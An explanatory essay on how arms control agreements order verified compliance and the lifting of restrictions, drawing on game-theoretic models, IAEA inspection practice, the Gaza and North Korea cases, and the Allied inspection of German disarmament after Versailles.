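# Sequencing verified compliance and the lifting of restrictions in arms control agreements

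## What it means to tie the lifting of restrictions to verified compliance

Under the plan for the Gaza Strip that the UN Security Council endorsed in November 2025, Israeli troops are to withdraw in stages, following milestones linked to the disarmament of the territory's armed groups. Independent monitors are to verify the disarmament.

Arms control settlements have tied the lifting of restrictions to verified compliance since at least the end of the First World War. One side is under a restriction, such as an occupation, sanctions or a cap on what it may build. The other side agrees to lift the restriction after inspectors confirm that the restricted side has done what it promised. *Relief* is the general word for lifting a restriction, whether troops go home, sanctions end or a cap rises.

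An agreement that ties relief to verified compliance has six parts: the restriction, the acts required of the restricted side, an inspector, a body that certifies compliance, the relief, and a remedy if a party defaults. Most of these are clear in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803 (2025)*, which carries the Gaza plan as an annex. The restriction is the presence of the Israeli army. The required acts are the destruction of tunnels, weapons factories and other military infrastructure, and the permanent decommissioning of weapons. Monitors carry out the inspections. The relief is the army's handover of territory to an international stabilization force.

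The resolution is less clear about the certifying body and the remedy for default. *Certification* is a named body's formal finding that the restricted side has carried out a required step, such as a signed finding that the last rocket factory in a district is gone. The resolution leaves the Israeli army, the stabilization force, the guarantors and the United States to agree on the standards, milestones and timeframes for the withdrawal. No clause assigns any of them to declare a milestone met, and one of the four is the army that would have to withdraw. If Hamas delays or refuses, the plan is to proceed in the areas that the army has handed over. The army may also keep a perimeter presence until Gaza is secure from "any resurgent terror threat".

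*Sequencing* is the order in which one side must take its compliance steps and the other its relief steps. Diplomats can spend as long on the order as on the steps themselves. For example, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in June that efforts over Iran's nuclear programme had turned to a preliminary deal that would leave the nuclear issues for later.

Whatever the order, inspectors need a *baseline declaration*, the restricted party's initial account of what it holds, to check later steps against. If a state declares 100 missiles and inspectors watch the destruction of 60, they know to ask about the other 40. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes around the world, has lacked this baseline for some states with little or no nuclear material, because an old form of agreement excuses them from an initial report. The IAEA gives the missing report as one reason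 why it struggles to draw a sound conclusion about these states, and for 2024 it drew none for the 15 concerned.

### Four ways to order the steps

A *precondition* is a step that one side must finish, and that someone must verify, before the other side has to do anything. Under the Gaza plan, all the hostages had to come back before Israel was obliged to release 250 prisoners serving life sentences and 1,700 Gazans detained after 7 October 2023. A bargain made up entirely of preconditions protects the side that imposes the restriction and leaves nearly all the risk with the complying side, which has nothing left to withhold once it has complied.

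In a *step-for-step exchange*, which diplomats also call "action for action", the parties divide compliance and relief into matched portions and trade them in turn. In a grim example from the same plan, Israel was to return the remains of 15 dead Gazans for those of each dead Israeli hostage. A party that defaults midway gains at most one portion without giving its match in return. But the method works only with things that can be divided, such as a list of sanctions, and not with a single reactor. Each portion also needs its own certification, so every added step gives the parties another occasion to quarrel.

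Granting relief before compliance shifts the risk to the side that grants it. Under the Gaza plan, full aid was to enter as soon as the parties accepted the plan, before anyone had surrendered a weapon. A side may grant relief early because civilians need it immediately or because the other side won't negotiate otherwise. It then depends on the recipient's good faith or on its own ability to withdraw the relief.

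The last design needs no certifier because it uses a *sunset*, a fixed date on which a restriction ends. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) observe in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the treaty has now expired with nothing to replace it. The cap lapsed without anyone having to find either side compliant. A restricted party may like a sunset because no hostile vote can postpone it, while the other side may dislike it because the restriction ends whatever the inspectors have found.

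A *relaxation condition* is a stated condition that, when met, makes a limit less strict without removing it, while a *termination condition* ends the agreement altogether. Suppose that states agreed to cap *compute*, the computing power used to train or run AI systems. A clause that raised the cap tenfold once a named body had certified a safety method would be a relaxation condition. If the same certification ended the agreement, it would be a termination condition. No international agreement of this sort is in force.

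### Who reports and who decides

The body that inspects is often different from the one that certifies compliance. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, went to the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors and, in parallel, to the UN Security Council. Inspectors can establish whether a quantity of uranium is where Iran declared it to be, but governments decide by vote whether a discrepancy amounts to default and what should follow.

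There are decent reasons to have inspectors establish the facts and governments decide on relief. Inspectors have instruments and access, but they have no troops to withdraw or sanctions to lift, and few governments would let a technical agency bind them on either. Inspectors would also come under heavy pressure over their findings if those findings automatically triggered troop movements. But under this arrangement, relief may not follow compliance. A restricted party can satisfy every inspector and still wait because a government with a vote has other reasons to keep the restriction, or it can fall short and receive relief anyway because the voting governments have grown tired of enforcing the restriction.

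Inspectors can also differ in how they describe a state's compliance. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study for a US defence think tank, describe such a difference over Iraq between 1991 and 2003. The last head of the UN's first special inspection commission stressed what Iraq had failed to do, while the head of the IAEA stressed what it had done. Koch and colleagues cannot tell whether the two men held Iraq to different standards or whether Iraq had become more open about its nuclear work than about its other weapons. They report that only the United States and Britain, among the permanent members of the Security Council, insisted on complete compliance.

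Some agreements have no common body to certify compliance. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe how Washington and Moscow each collected data by satellite and later by inspection, then judged the other's compliance for themselves. They could raise disputes in a joint commission. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed such radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward, so this one was a violation, though it had little military significance because it was unsuitable for guiding a missile defence. Satellites had established the radar's location, but how much the violation mattered was a political choice. The Reagan administration pursued it forcefully. It had recently announced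 a missile defence programme that the treaty did not permit, and the accusation helped it answer Soviet objections. Moscow eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

### Correctness and completeness

An inspector can check a declaration for *correctness*, meaning that what the party declared is true, and *completeness*, meaning that it left nothing undeclared. If a state declares 100 missiles and has 100 in its depots, its declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the state has 20 more in a tunnel.

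Inspectors can finish verifying the destruction of declared missiles because they know how many there are and where they are kept. They can match the serial numbers and watch the missiles being cut up. Checking for undeclared missiles has no such end point, because inspectors don't know where any might be. Each search that finds nothing raises their confidence a little, but no number of searches can prove that no missiles remain hidden. The restricted party cannot prove this either, even if it is honest.

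For years, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites. The discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons programme in 1991 prompted the agency's member states to strengthen the system with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Mayhew and colleagues compare Iraq with South Africa, which dismantled its own nuclear weapons and then had to convince others that it had declared everything. South Africa gave the agency access "any time, anywhere", which inspectors used to reconstruct the programme's history.

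Even when a state has a protocol in force and has accepted the extra access, the IAEA can take a long time to conclude that *all* of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For 2024, it reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol. For another 61, it reached the conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. In June 2026, the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, gave the agency's board newer figures of 75 states with the wider conclusion and 63 under evaluation. A continuing evaluation does not mean that a state is hiding something.

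Greater access also carries a risk for the restricted side. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) discusses an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that an inspection thorough enough to show that a base holds no banned weapons may also show an enemy how to attack the base. A party that opens everything to inspection before it receives any relief cannot take back the military information it has revealed.

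Negotiators have usually accepted less than certainty. Podvig and Woolf describe the working standard of the US–Soviet treaties as the ability to detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond. Paul Nitze, defending the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the US Senate, claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence". If relief from restrictions depends only on eliminating the declared items, both sides can tell when it is due. If inspectors must also be sure that nothing else exists, relief may never fall due, and a certifier who would rather keep the restriction can always ask for another search.

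### What treaty law adds

The simplest legal device is a condition written into the text. If a treaty requires an army to withdraw only after a named body has certified disarmament, the army can stay until then without breaching the treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) likewise allows parties to end or suspend a treaty in whatever way the treaty provides.

Article 60 of the convention covers default. A *material breach* is a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not sanction, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. When one party to a two-sided treaty commits such a breach, the other may rely on it to end the treaty, or to suspend all or some of it. With many parties the rules are tighter:

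- The other parties may suspend or terminate the treaty if they agree unanimously.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulter.
- Any other innocent party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position as to further performance. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since one state's secret rearmament endangers all the others.

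Article 60 is weaker than it seems. A state that invokes a breach must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If someone objects and a year passes without a solution, either side can request a conciliation commission, which has another twelve months to issue a non-binding report. The parties therefore still have to settle who certifies the breach. Drafters can avoid some of this by including provisions on breach in the treaty itself, which Article 60 leaves intact. But because the convention governs treaties between states, Article 60 does not directly apply to many of the most important bargains, which are Security Council resolutions, political understandings or deals with armed groups.

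### What each side can take back

Legal rights aside, a party's protection against default depends on what it can undo in practice. Troops that have left can return, though this costs money and may lead to deaths. Governments can reimpose sanctions, but by then traders have signed contracts and allies may not follow. They cannot recover unfrozen funds once the restricted side has spent them.

Drafters therefore distinguish between *suspending* and *terminating* restrictions. Suspension is relief that the giver can easily withdraw, as when a president waives a sanctions law for 120 days at a time. Termination takes a new decision to undo, so a legislature that has repealed a sanctions law would have to pass another. (In the Vienna Convention, the same two terms apply to the treaty as a whole, and a party that suspends it must also refrain from acts that obstruct its resumption.) A *snapback*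 makes even UN sanctions fairly easy to restore, because it brings them back without a vote that a veto could block. For example, the *U.S. Statement* to the IAEA's board refers to the return of UN sanctions on Iran under six earlier resolutions.

A restricted state cannot recover a missile it has destroyed, but it may still be able to build another. *The Irreversibility Paradox* therefore treats irreversibility as a spectrum, from a state that has scrapped its weapons but kept its factories to one that has given up both. The more production capacity a state keeps, the more it has to fall back on if the promised relief never comes, and the more its opponents worry about *breakout*, a rush to a prohibited capability before others can respond.

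Inspection works against breakout only if it is quick. In July 2025, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect any diversion of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, within one month. By June 2026, according to the head of the IAEA (2026), the agency had been unable for a year to verify 440 kg of such uranium in Iran. Israel and the United States had bombed nuclear sites there in June 2025, and inspectors had not been able to return to them.

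These differences shape what each side will agree to do first, and who stands to gain by defaulting at each point. They also explain why states rarely bind themselves for good. Nearly all arms control treaties let a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea invoked such a clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the United States did so to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. *The Irreversibility Paradox* compares six agreements and finds, somewhat unexpectedly, that the more flexible ones were more durable. Six varied cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and the paper itself describes the comparison as a "first cut".

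## Why each side wants the other to move first

Compliance and sanctions relief rarely happen at the same time, so one side usually has to go first. A state that complies first has nothing left to withhold, and governments that lift sanctions first are in much the same position.

Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Two parties can see a deal that would leave both better off, but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep its half later. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that under broad conditions there is some settlement that two rational states would both prefer to a costly war. He gave two basic reasons why they might still fail to reach it, and both apply to disarmament. States have private information about their strength and resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit themselves to a bargain.

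Private parties can often rely on a court to enforce their promises. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out that a company benefits from its "right" to be sued, since few people would lend to a company they could not take to court. He contrasts this with a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but cannot trust him to keep quiet. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper could not enforce the promise. Governments are often in the same position as the kidnapper and his prisoner, because no court can force a great power to lift its sanctions.

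### Ten small trades instead of one

Suppose a coalition has imposed sanctions on a state, the target, because of its missiles. The target would lose 60 units of whatever it values if it disarmed, and gain 100 if the sanctions were lifted. The coalition would gain 80 from the target's disarmament and lose 30 by lifting the sanctions. If both sides follow through, the target has a net gain of 40 and the coalition has a net gain of 50.

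This deal is likely to fail if the sides exchange only once. If the target disarms first, the coalition has already gained its 80 and can avoid losing 30 by keeping the sanctions. If the coalition lifts the sanctions first, the target has already gained its 100 and can avoid losing 60 by keeping the missiles. Each side can see this in advance, so neither wants to move first.

Schelling proposes a step-for-step exchange. He imagines two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second has a reason to keep the money once the other has paid, but if they pay in small instalments, each can test the other's good faith while risking only a small sum. Negotiators later tried this step-for-step approach with North Korea.

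The coalition and the target could divide their deal into ten equal steps. In each step, the target gives up missiles it values at 6 and receives relief it values at 10. The coalition gets disarmament it values at 8 and loses 3 by granting the relief. Each completed step therefore gains the target 4 and the coalition 5. Whoever moves second can still default, which saves the target 6 or the coalition 3, but the other side then stops trading and the defaulter loses its gains from the remaining steps.

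| Step at which the second mover defaults | Target saves | Target forfeits | Coalition saves | Coalition forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Until near the end, both sides do better by completing the deal than by defaulting. Defaulting becomes the better choice for the target at step 9 and for the coalition at step 10. The target gives up more relative to what it gains, so it needs the prospect of more future trades to keep complying.

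A problem at the last step can prevent the whole exchange. At step 10, the last, the second mover has nothing left to forfeit and defaults. The first mover foresees this and refuses to begin step 10. Step 9 is now the last step, so the second mover would default there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, note this problem in a model where two people contribute to a joint project over a fixed number of rounds. Without a bonus for finishing, neither contributes in the last round, and so neither contributes in the round before. Any bargain with a known end has this weakness, including a time-limited pause in AI development.

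The unravelling argument holds only if each side knows which step is the last, knows what every step is worth to the other, and expects the other to reason all the way back to the first step. Governments rarely know this much about each other, and a deal can get well under way before anyone worries about how it will finish, though the final steps remain the weakest.

### When steps cannot be undone

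The main model in Lockwood and Thomas has no final round. Two players each choose a level of cooperation in every round, and they may raise it but never lower it. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other's. Disarmament is one of their examples, because complex weapons may be difficult to rebuild once a state has destroyed them.

When cooperation is irreversible, each player is protected because its partner cannot undo what it has already done. But neither player can punish cheating by undoing its own cooperation, so its only threat is to stop increasing it. If both players cooperated fully at once, they would have nothing left to withhold. They therefore have to increase their cooperation gradually, and they never quite reach the level they are approaching.

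In one of Lockwood and Thomas's numerical examples, the ideal level of cooperation is 1, and the players value a gain in the next round at 80% of the same gain now. The best path they can sustain starts at 0.4 and rises slowly towards 0.8. In a disarmament deal, that would leave about a fifth of the weapons in place. The path stops short because, near full cooperation, another joint step brings almost no extra benefit, while a player still gains noticeably by skipping its own share. Lockwood and Thomas also try a version in which each further step is worth as much as the one before. Players who are patient enough can then get as close as they like to the ideal, but less patient ones never start.

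In one model, a small amount of reversibility helps. It makes backsliding more attractive, but it also lets each player punish a default by taking something back, and the second effect is stronger. This supports suspending sanctions before terminating them. The model gives both players the same costs and options, but in most real bargains one side destroys equipment while the other signs waivers.

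### Protecting the last step

An *outside stake* is something beyond the deal that a party would lose by defaulting, such as a trade agreement or its reputation with other governments. In the ten-step example, a stake worth more than 6 to the target, or more than 3 to the coalition, makes the second mover perform at step 10. Both sides then perform the earlier steps too, because the first mover no longer expects a default at the end. Schelling thinks many agreements hold only because the parties expect to make others later and don't want to ruin the chance.

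Making the last step small reduces the gain from defaulting on it. But if the parties shrink only the last step, the target reaches step 9 with almost nothing left to lose and defaults there instead, so each step has to be smaller than the one before. Suppose the target moves second and each step is three-fifths the size of the previous one. The first step then covers about 40% of the missiles and the last about 0.4%. An outside stake of 0.25 is enough to keep the target complying throughout, whereas equal steps needed a stake of more than 6. In the version of Lockwood and Thomas's model where every step is equally valuable, the steps on the best path also shrink by a constant factor.

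One drawback of tapering is that the coalition must grant 40% of the relief at the outset, when it has least reason to trust the target, whereas Schelling advises starting with minor bargains for practice. Another is that the last weapons may matter most. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, observe that limiting a technically proficient state to 100 nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than allowing it none, because cheating on a total ban would shift the balance of power further.

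In *escrow*, a third party holds what one side owes and releases it when the other side performs. The coalition could deposit the target's frozen funds with a neutral bank, which would pay them out once inspectors certified that the missiles were gone. The target would no longer depend on the coalition's goodwill, and the coalition would not lose the funds if the target kept its missiles. This works for money and perhaps for nuclear material, but nobody can put the withdrawal of an army in escrow. The parties could also still disagree about whether the inspectors should certify compliance.

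A third state could instead guarantee the deal by promising to punish whoever defaults. The guarantor must then be willing to act, and Schelling uses the example of a house buyer to show why it might not be. The buyer bets a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, so that he can truthfully tell the seller that a higher price would make him lose the bet. But the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, a defaulting state can offer the guarantor something in return for not punishing it.

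Penalties are easier to believe when they are also divided into small steps. Schelling gives the example of a donor that threatens to end all foreign aid over a small misuse of funds. The recipient may not take the threat seriously, since ending aid would hurt both sides, but a small cut for each small misuse is plausible. A coalition could likewise restore one sanction for each missed step. If no promise or penalty is enough, the parties can try to remove the opportunity to cheat. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness.

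### How many clean inspections are enough

The ten-step example assumed that each side could see whether the other had performed. A hidden stock of missiles breaks that assumption. Suppose the coalition thinks there is a 30% chance that the target has one, and that each inspection has a 20% chance of finding it if it exists. If there is no stock, every inspection will be clean. If there is one, ten inspections in a row will miss it with a probability of 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. The chance that a stock exists after ten clean inspections is therefore:

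(0.3 × 0.8¹⁰) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.7) ≈ 4.4%

The coalition's suspicion falls to 25.5% after one clean inspection and 12.3% after five. It would fall to about 0.5% after twenty, but it never reaches zero.

This calculation assumes that the inspections are *independent*, meaning that each has a 20% chance of finding a stock if one exists, whatever happened in earlier inspections. They are not independent if inspectors keep returning to the same depots, or if the target has put the missiles somewhere inspectors are not allowed to go. At worst, the nine later inspections repeat the first, and suspicion stays at 25.5%. The calculation also assumes that there are no false alarms.

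The starting suspicion matters as well. A government that began at 60% would still be at 13.9% after the same ten inspections. Two governments can therefore reason correctly from the same results and still disagree about whether relief is due.

So drafters have to specify in the agreement how much evidence of compliance is enough. In the original example, ten clean inspections would bring suspicion below 5%, and seventeen would bring it below 1%. But suspicion is a matter of opinion, and a target would be foolish to disarm in return for relief that depended on the coalition's opinion. A condition that everyone can count is safer, such as ten clean inspections at sites the inspectors choose. Schelling argues more generally that parties may have to base a bargain on what they can observe, even if they care about something else, and draw an arbitrary line between performance and default. For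 example, an employer might treat a specified loss of inventory as evidence of theft.

Checking a state's compliance also requires a record of what it did. Iraq destroyed weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, which made its later claims much harder to check. Checking a promise of relief requires a starting figure. In 1950, the US Economic Cooperation Administration said it would give larger aid allotments to Marshall Plan countries with especially sound policies. Schelling notes that because it had not set the base figures, nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had received its reward.

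### Inspections that reveal too much

More inspections would reduce the coalition's suspicion, but they may also endanger the target. Coe and Vaynman call this the *trade-off between transparency and security*. They model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that might respond with an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up. A deal between them has to meet two requirements.

The first is transparency. Monitoring has to be good enough that cheating does not pay. Leaving out the discount for delay, their condition is:

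[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose the deal can offer a state at most S = 20 for complying. Arming successfully would gain it G = 100 compared with being caught and punished by its rival, and it loses k = 2 by trying. If a secret effort to arm has a 10% chance of success in a given period (λ = 0.1), the chance that monitoring detects it (τ) must be at least a third. If the chance of success is 20%, the required detection rate rises to about 88%. A state that can build weapons quickly must therefore accept much closer monitoring.

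The other requirement, security, is that monitoring must not give the rival so much military information that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If transparency requires more openness than security allows, no deal will work. Coe and Vaynman find that when inspections reveal nothing else of military value, a deal is always possible and monitoring never has to be perfect.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what else inspectors would see. In Iraq, the Special Security Office both concealed weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq mostly obstructed visits to places connected with his security. They conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. This conclusion is speculative because it assumes the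 United States would have accepted a clean result from a government it wanted to remove.

The negotiations over the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles are better evidence, because the inspection plan changed and an agreement followed. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it could not safely let Soviet inspectors into its own factories. The later plan gave inspectors access to fewer sites. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals were using secrecy to hide incompetence.

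Countries can limit some weapons without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships because spies could easily see one under construction. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, partly because factories could switch from civilian to military production. Inspections might have solved this problem, but Britain feared that they would expose how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, so the problem is widespread.

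A neutral inspectorate could in principle report only whether a state had complied and keep everything else secret. But both sides would have to trust it, and the United States reportedly used the UN inspection teams in Iraq to gather intelligence. So the target has good reason to open its military sites last, after receiving most of the relief. The coalition wants to inspect them first, because they are an obvious place to hide missiles.

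### The argument over strict preconditions

A coalition that insists on full disarmament before any relief keeps its leverage until the work is done. If it releases money earlier, the target can spend it on the banned programme, and nobody can reliably separate the money that buys food from the money that buys missile parts. Early relief also removes the pressure that brought the target to negotiate. *How to Structure Sanctions Relief in Any Future DPRK Deal*, a 38 North analysis of US policy, argues that North Korea would have "no compelling reason" to keep an agreement if it received relief without taking the required steps. The coalition also cannot count on restoring what it has lifted. Russia and China would readily vote to end UN sanctions on North Korea, but they would demand strong proof of cheating before voting to bring them back. Finally, having the target disarm first reduces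 the gain from defaulting. In the missile example, the coalition can gain only 30 by defaulting after the target disarms, whereas the target could gain 60 by defaulting if the coalition gave relief first.

The target has more to lose by moving first. If it disarms and the coalition defaults, it loses 60, twice what the coalition would lose by lifting sanctions for nothing. It has also lost weapons that might have deterred an attack. Few governments would take that risk on the word of an adversary whose next leader may repudiate the deal. The Trump administration demanded that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons before receiving any sanctions relief, and 38 North judged that this would "almost certainly doom" the negotiations. Even if North Korea agreed, it would have little stake in the deal during the early stages, when problems are most likely. Relief is also slow to arrive. Banks and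 companies stayed away from Iran after governments lifted sanctions, because they doubted the agreement would last. While the two sides argue over who goes first, the target keeps its weapons and can build more.

38 North proposes trading steps that are about equally hard to reverse. North Korea would begin by dismantling its nuclear facilities at Yongbyon. In return, the United States might ease the measures that prevent foreign companies from forming joint ventures in North Korea to make consumer goods. The agreement would include a snapback in case North Korea cheated.

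## Germany 1919–1930: evacuating the Rhineland in return for disarmament

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to disarm years before the Allies had to begin leaving the Rhineland. Germany had until 31 March 1920 to cut its army to 100,000 men and hand over its surplus weapons. It also had to abolish conscription and its General Staff, and give up tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas. The Allies would occupy German territory west of the Rhine and would not have to leave any of it until five years after the treaty came into force. Germany took no part in the negotiations and signed in June 1919 because refusal would probably have brought an invasion.

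The victors wanted German disarmament for different reasons. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, found that none of them had fought the war for it. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, was campaigning on a promise to end conscription, and he could bring his troops home sooner if Germany had almost no army. President Woodrow Wilson hoped that other countries would disarm next. The French expected Germany to seek revenge whoever governed it and saw disarmament as one of several ways to keep it weak, so they had little reason to leave the Rhineland early.

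### A calendar with a condition attached

Under Article 428 of the treaty, Allied troops would stay for fifteen years as a guarantee that Germany carried out its terms (US State Department, Office of the Historian, annotated edition, *Section I.—Western Europe (Art. 428 to 432)*). Under Article 429, they would leave the Cologne zone after five years, the Coblenz zone after ten, and Mainz and the remaining occupied territory after fifteen, but only "if the conditions of the present Treaty are faithfully carried out by Germany".

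Article 429 made the scheduled withdrawals conditional on German compliance, but for the first two it did not name a judge, set a standard beyond the word "faithfully" or provide a procedure for disputes. The drafters did name judges for other decisions. The last paragraph of the same article allowed the Allied governments to delay the final withdrawal if they considered the guarantees against German aggression insufficient. Under Article 430, the Allies would reoccupy territory at once if the Reparation Commission, which oversaw German payments for war damage, found that Germany was refusing to pay.

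Article 430 also applied only to reparations, and nothing in this group of articles gave the Allies a matching right to reoccupy the Rhineland if Germany rearmed. Under Article 431, the troops would leave immediately if Germany complied with all its undertakings before the fifteen years were up, but again the article did not specify who would decide whether Germany had complied.

The inspection clauses were far more precise. Articles 203 to 210, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, provided for separate military, naval and air commissions to oversee the disarmament steps that had deadlines. Their members could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. Germany had to tell them where its stocks and arms factories were, supply labour for the destruction and pay all the costs. But the treaty gave the commissions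 no power to certify that Germany had earned an evacuation.

The peace conference had been divided over how long inspections should last. Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister, refused to sign if the disarmament clauses had a time limit, while the Americans and British wanted only temporary inspections. They compromised on temporary commissions, followed by Article 213, which required Germany, for as long as the treaty remained in force, to assist any investigation that the Council of the League of Nations approved by majority vote. The French had wanted the League to investigate automatically after a violation, but President Wilson insisted on letting the Council decide whether to investigate.

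The German delegation objected that the occupation would use up money that could otherwise pay reparations. It asked the Allies to leave within six months of signature, and argued that Germans would get used to hard terms more easily if they had some hope for the future. The Allies answered, in Wilson's words, that some parties to the peace had made promises that "proved untrustworthy". The preamble to the disarmament clauses did offer one further hope, since it presented German disarmament as making a general limitation of armaments possible. That limitation had no date either, and German officials later cited the lack of progress towards it when they asked for easier terms.

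### The control commission at work

The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission set up its headquarters in Berlin. Tanner counts about 400 Allied officers, another 1,000 support staff, and 33,381 inspections between September 1919 and early 1927. The US Senate had refused to ratify the treaty, so no Americans took part, and French officers filled the places meant for them. A French general presided, and France had four of the nine votes. In 1923 the Conference of Ambassadors, a standing body of Allied diplomats in Paris that supervised the commission, required it to decide unanimously. That gave the British a veto, and the work slowed considerably.

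The German authorities were supposed to declare their stocks, bring the surplus to places the commission chose and destroy it under the inspectors' supervision. This depended on a baseline declaration that the inspectors could check, and they never got a reliable one. By the time the treaty came into force in January 1920, the German army had demobilized and disposed of many of its weapons with no Allied officers watching. The two sides then argued over how much had gone before the counting began. Hansard (1920) records that in June 1920 the British government gave Parliament information about Germany's forces that the commission had not yet checked. The treaty also did not define "war material", so officers had to decide case by case whether items such as sporting rifles counted.

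Even so, by the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns, nearly 36 million shells and mines and more than 13,000 aircraft, according to newspaper figures that Tanner quotes. Much of this destruction followed Allied threats. At a conference at Spa in Belgium in 1920, Lloyd George complained that Germany still had ten times too many men under arms and six times too many artillery pieces. The Allies relaxed some deadlines and threatened to occupy more territory if Germany missed the new ones. In 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. By that autumn Germany had carried out most of the disarmament terms and asked the commission to leave. France refused because it valued the inspections as a way of containing Germany.

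The inspectors met obstruction throughout. The Allies had agreed to work through a German liaison committee, and the army put a general who strongly opposed the treaty in charge of it. Koch and colleagues recount that liaison officers blocked or delayed visits, often citing safety, and that the Germans almost always knew about "surprise" inspections in advance. At one plant in Saxony, inspectors found 600 hidden gun barrels. According to the Patea & Waverley Press's *Disarming Germany* (1925), General Morgan, a British member of the commission, described officers who had been shot at, pelted with stones and, at one barracks, drenched in hot soup. The commission resorted to paying informers up to 2.5% of the value of whatever they helped it find, with money the German government had to provide. Workers also disliked the commission because it closed factories when jobs were already short.

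In January 1923, French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. Germans responded with strikes and passive resistance, and the authorities stopped cooperating with French and Belgian inspectors, so the use of force to collect a debt stopped the Allies from checking disarmament. Koch and colleagues say inspections were almost completely banned for most of 1923, while Tanner thinks the crisis suspended them for almost two years. The occupation was bitter. 1914-1918-online's *Occupation after the War (Belgium and France)* (2015) reports that French troops killed thirteen people at the Krupp works in Essen in March and that the occupiers deported roughly 140,000 people in nine months.

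### What the inspectors could not reach

The destroyed rifles were easy to count, but from the beginning the army also worked to keep what it would need to expand again. General Hans von Seeckt, who headed the army from 1920, ran a General Staff disguised as the Troops Office and trained his small force as the core of a much larger one. *The Versailles Treaty*, from German History in Documents and Images, explains that the army hid weapons and supplied money and training to an illegal paramilitary force, the "black Reichswehr". From 1925, designers from the arms manufacturer Krupp worked under a false company name to develop tanks, which they called light, medium and heavy tractors.

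Germany did some of its most useful military work abroad. Krupp developed artillery and tanks in Sweden, and German designers built submarines in the Netherlands and elsewhere. After Germany and the Soviet Union signed the Treaty of Rapallo in 1922, their armies shared a tank-testing site at Kazan and an air base at Lipetsk, where almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained. The commission could go anywhere in Germany, but it had no such right in the Soviet Union. Not all of the work abroad was illegal, since, as Koch and colleagues note, the Treaty of Versailles did not explicitly forbid German-owned firms to make weapons in other countries.

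The military importance of this hidden work is disputed. Tanner doubts that the secretly trained reserves mattered much, because even fully mobilized German forces would have been smaller than France's active army alone, and they had no heavy weapons. He takes the continued research and testing more seriously, because it kept German industry from falling behind. Koch and colleagues likewise think few of the violations had much military effect individually, but together they prepared Germany to rearm in the 1930s.

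### The dispute over Cologne

The first withdrawal, from the Cologne zone, was due on 10 January 1925. During 1924, Britain and France hinted to Germany that they would leave on time if its disarmament was satisfactory. After the Ruhr crisis ended, the commission carried out a general inspection, making more than 2,000 visits in five months. It concluded that Germany had complied in 95% of cases, but that figure does not measure how much the other 5% mattered.

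In late December the Conference of Ambassadors decided unanimously that the troops would stay. The Auckland Star's *The Cologne Zone* (1924), a cable report from London, gives the official reason, which was that the inspectors' report was late. Koch and colleagues date to the same month a commission report that listed several defaults:

- Germany had reconstructed its General Staff.
- The army was recruiting and training volunteers outside the permitted system.
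- Germany had not finished converting its arms factories and still held too much military equipment.
- It had not reorganized its police or banned trade in war material.

The decision over Cologne involved more than German disarmament from the start. According to a British diplomatic correspondent quoted in *The Cologne Zone*, Britain wanted to leave, while France wanted to stay as long as possible. While France could point to defaults, "whether the defaults are serious or not", Britain was in a weak position to argue. London also hoped to use the extra time to find some guarantee for France against a German attack.

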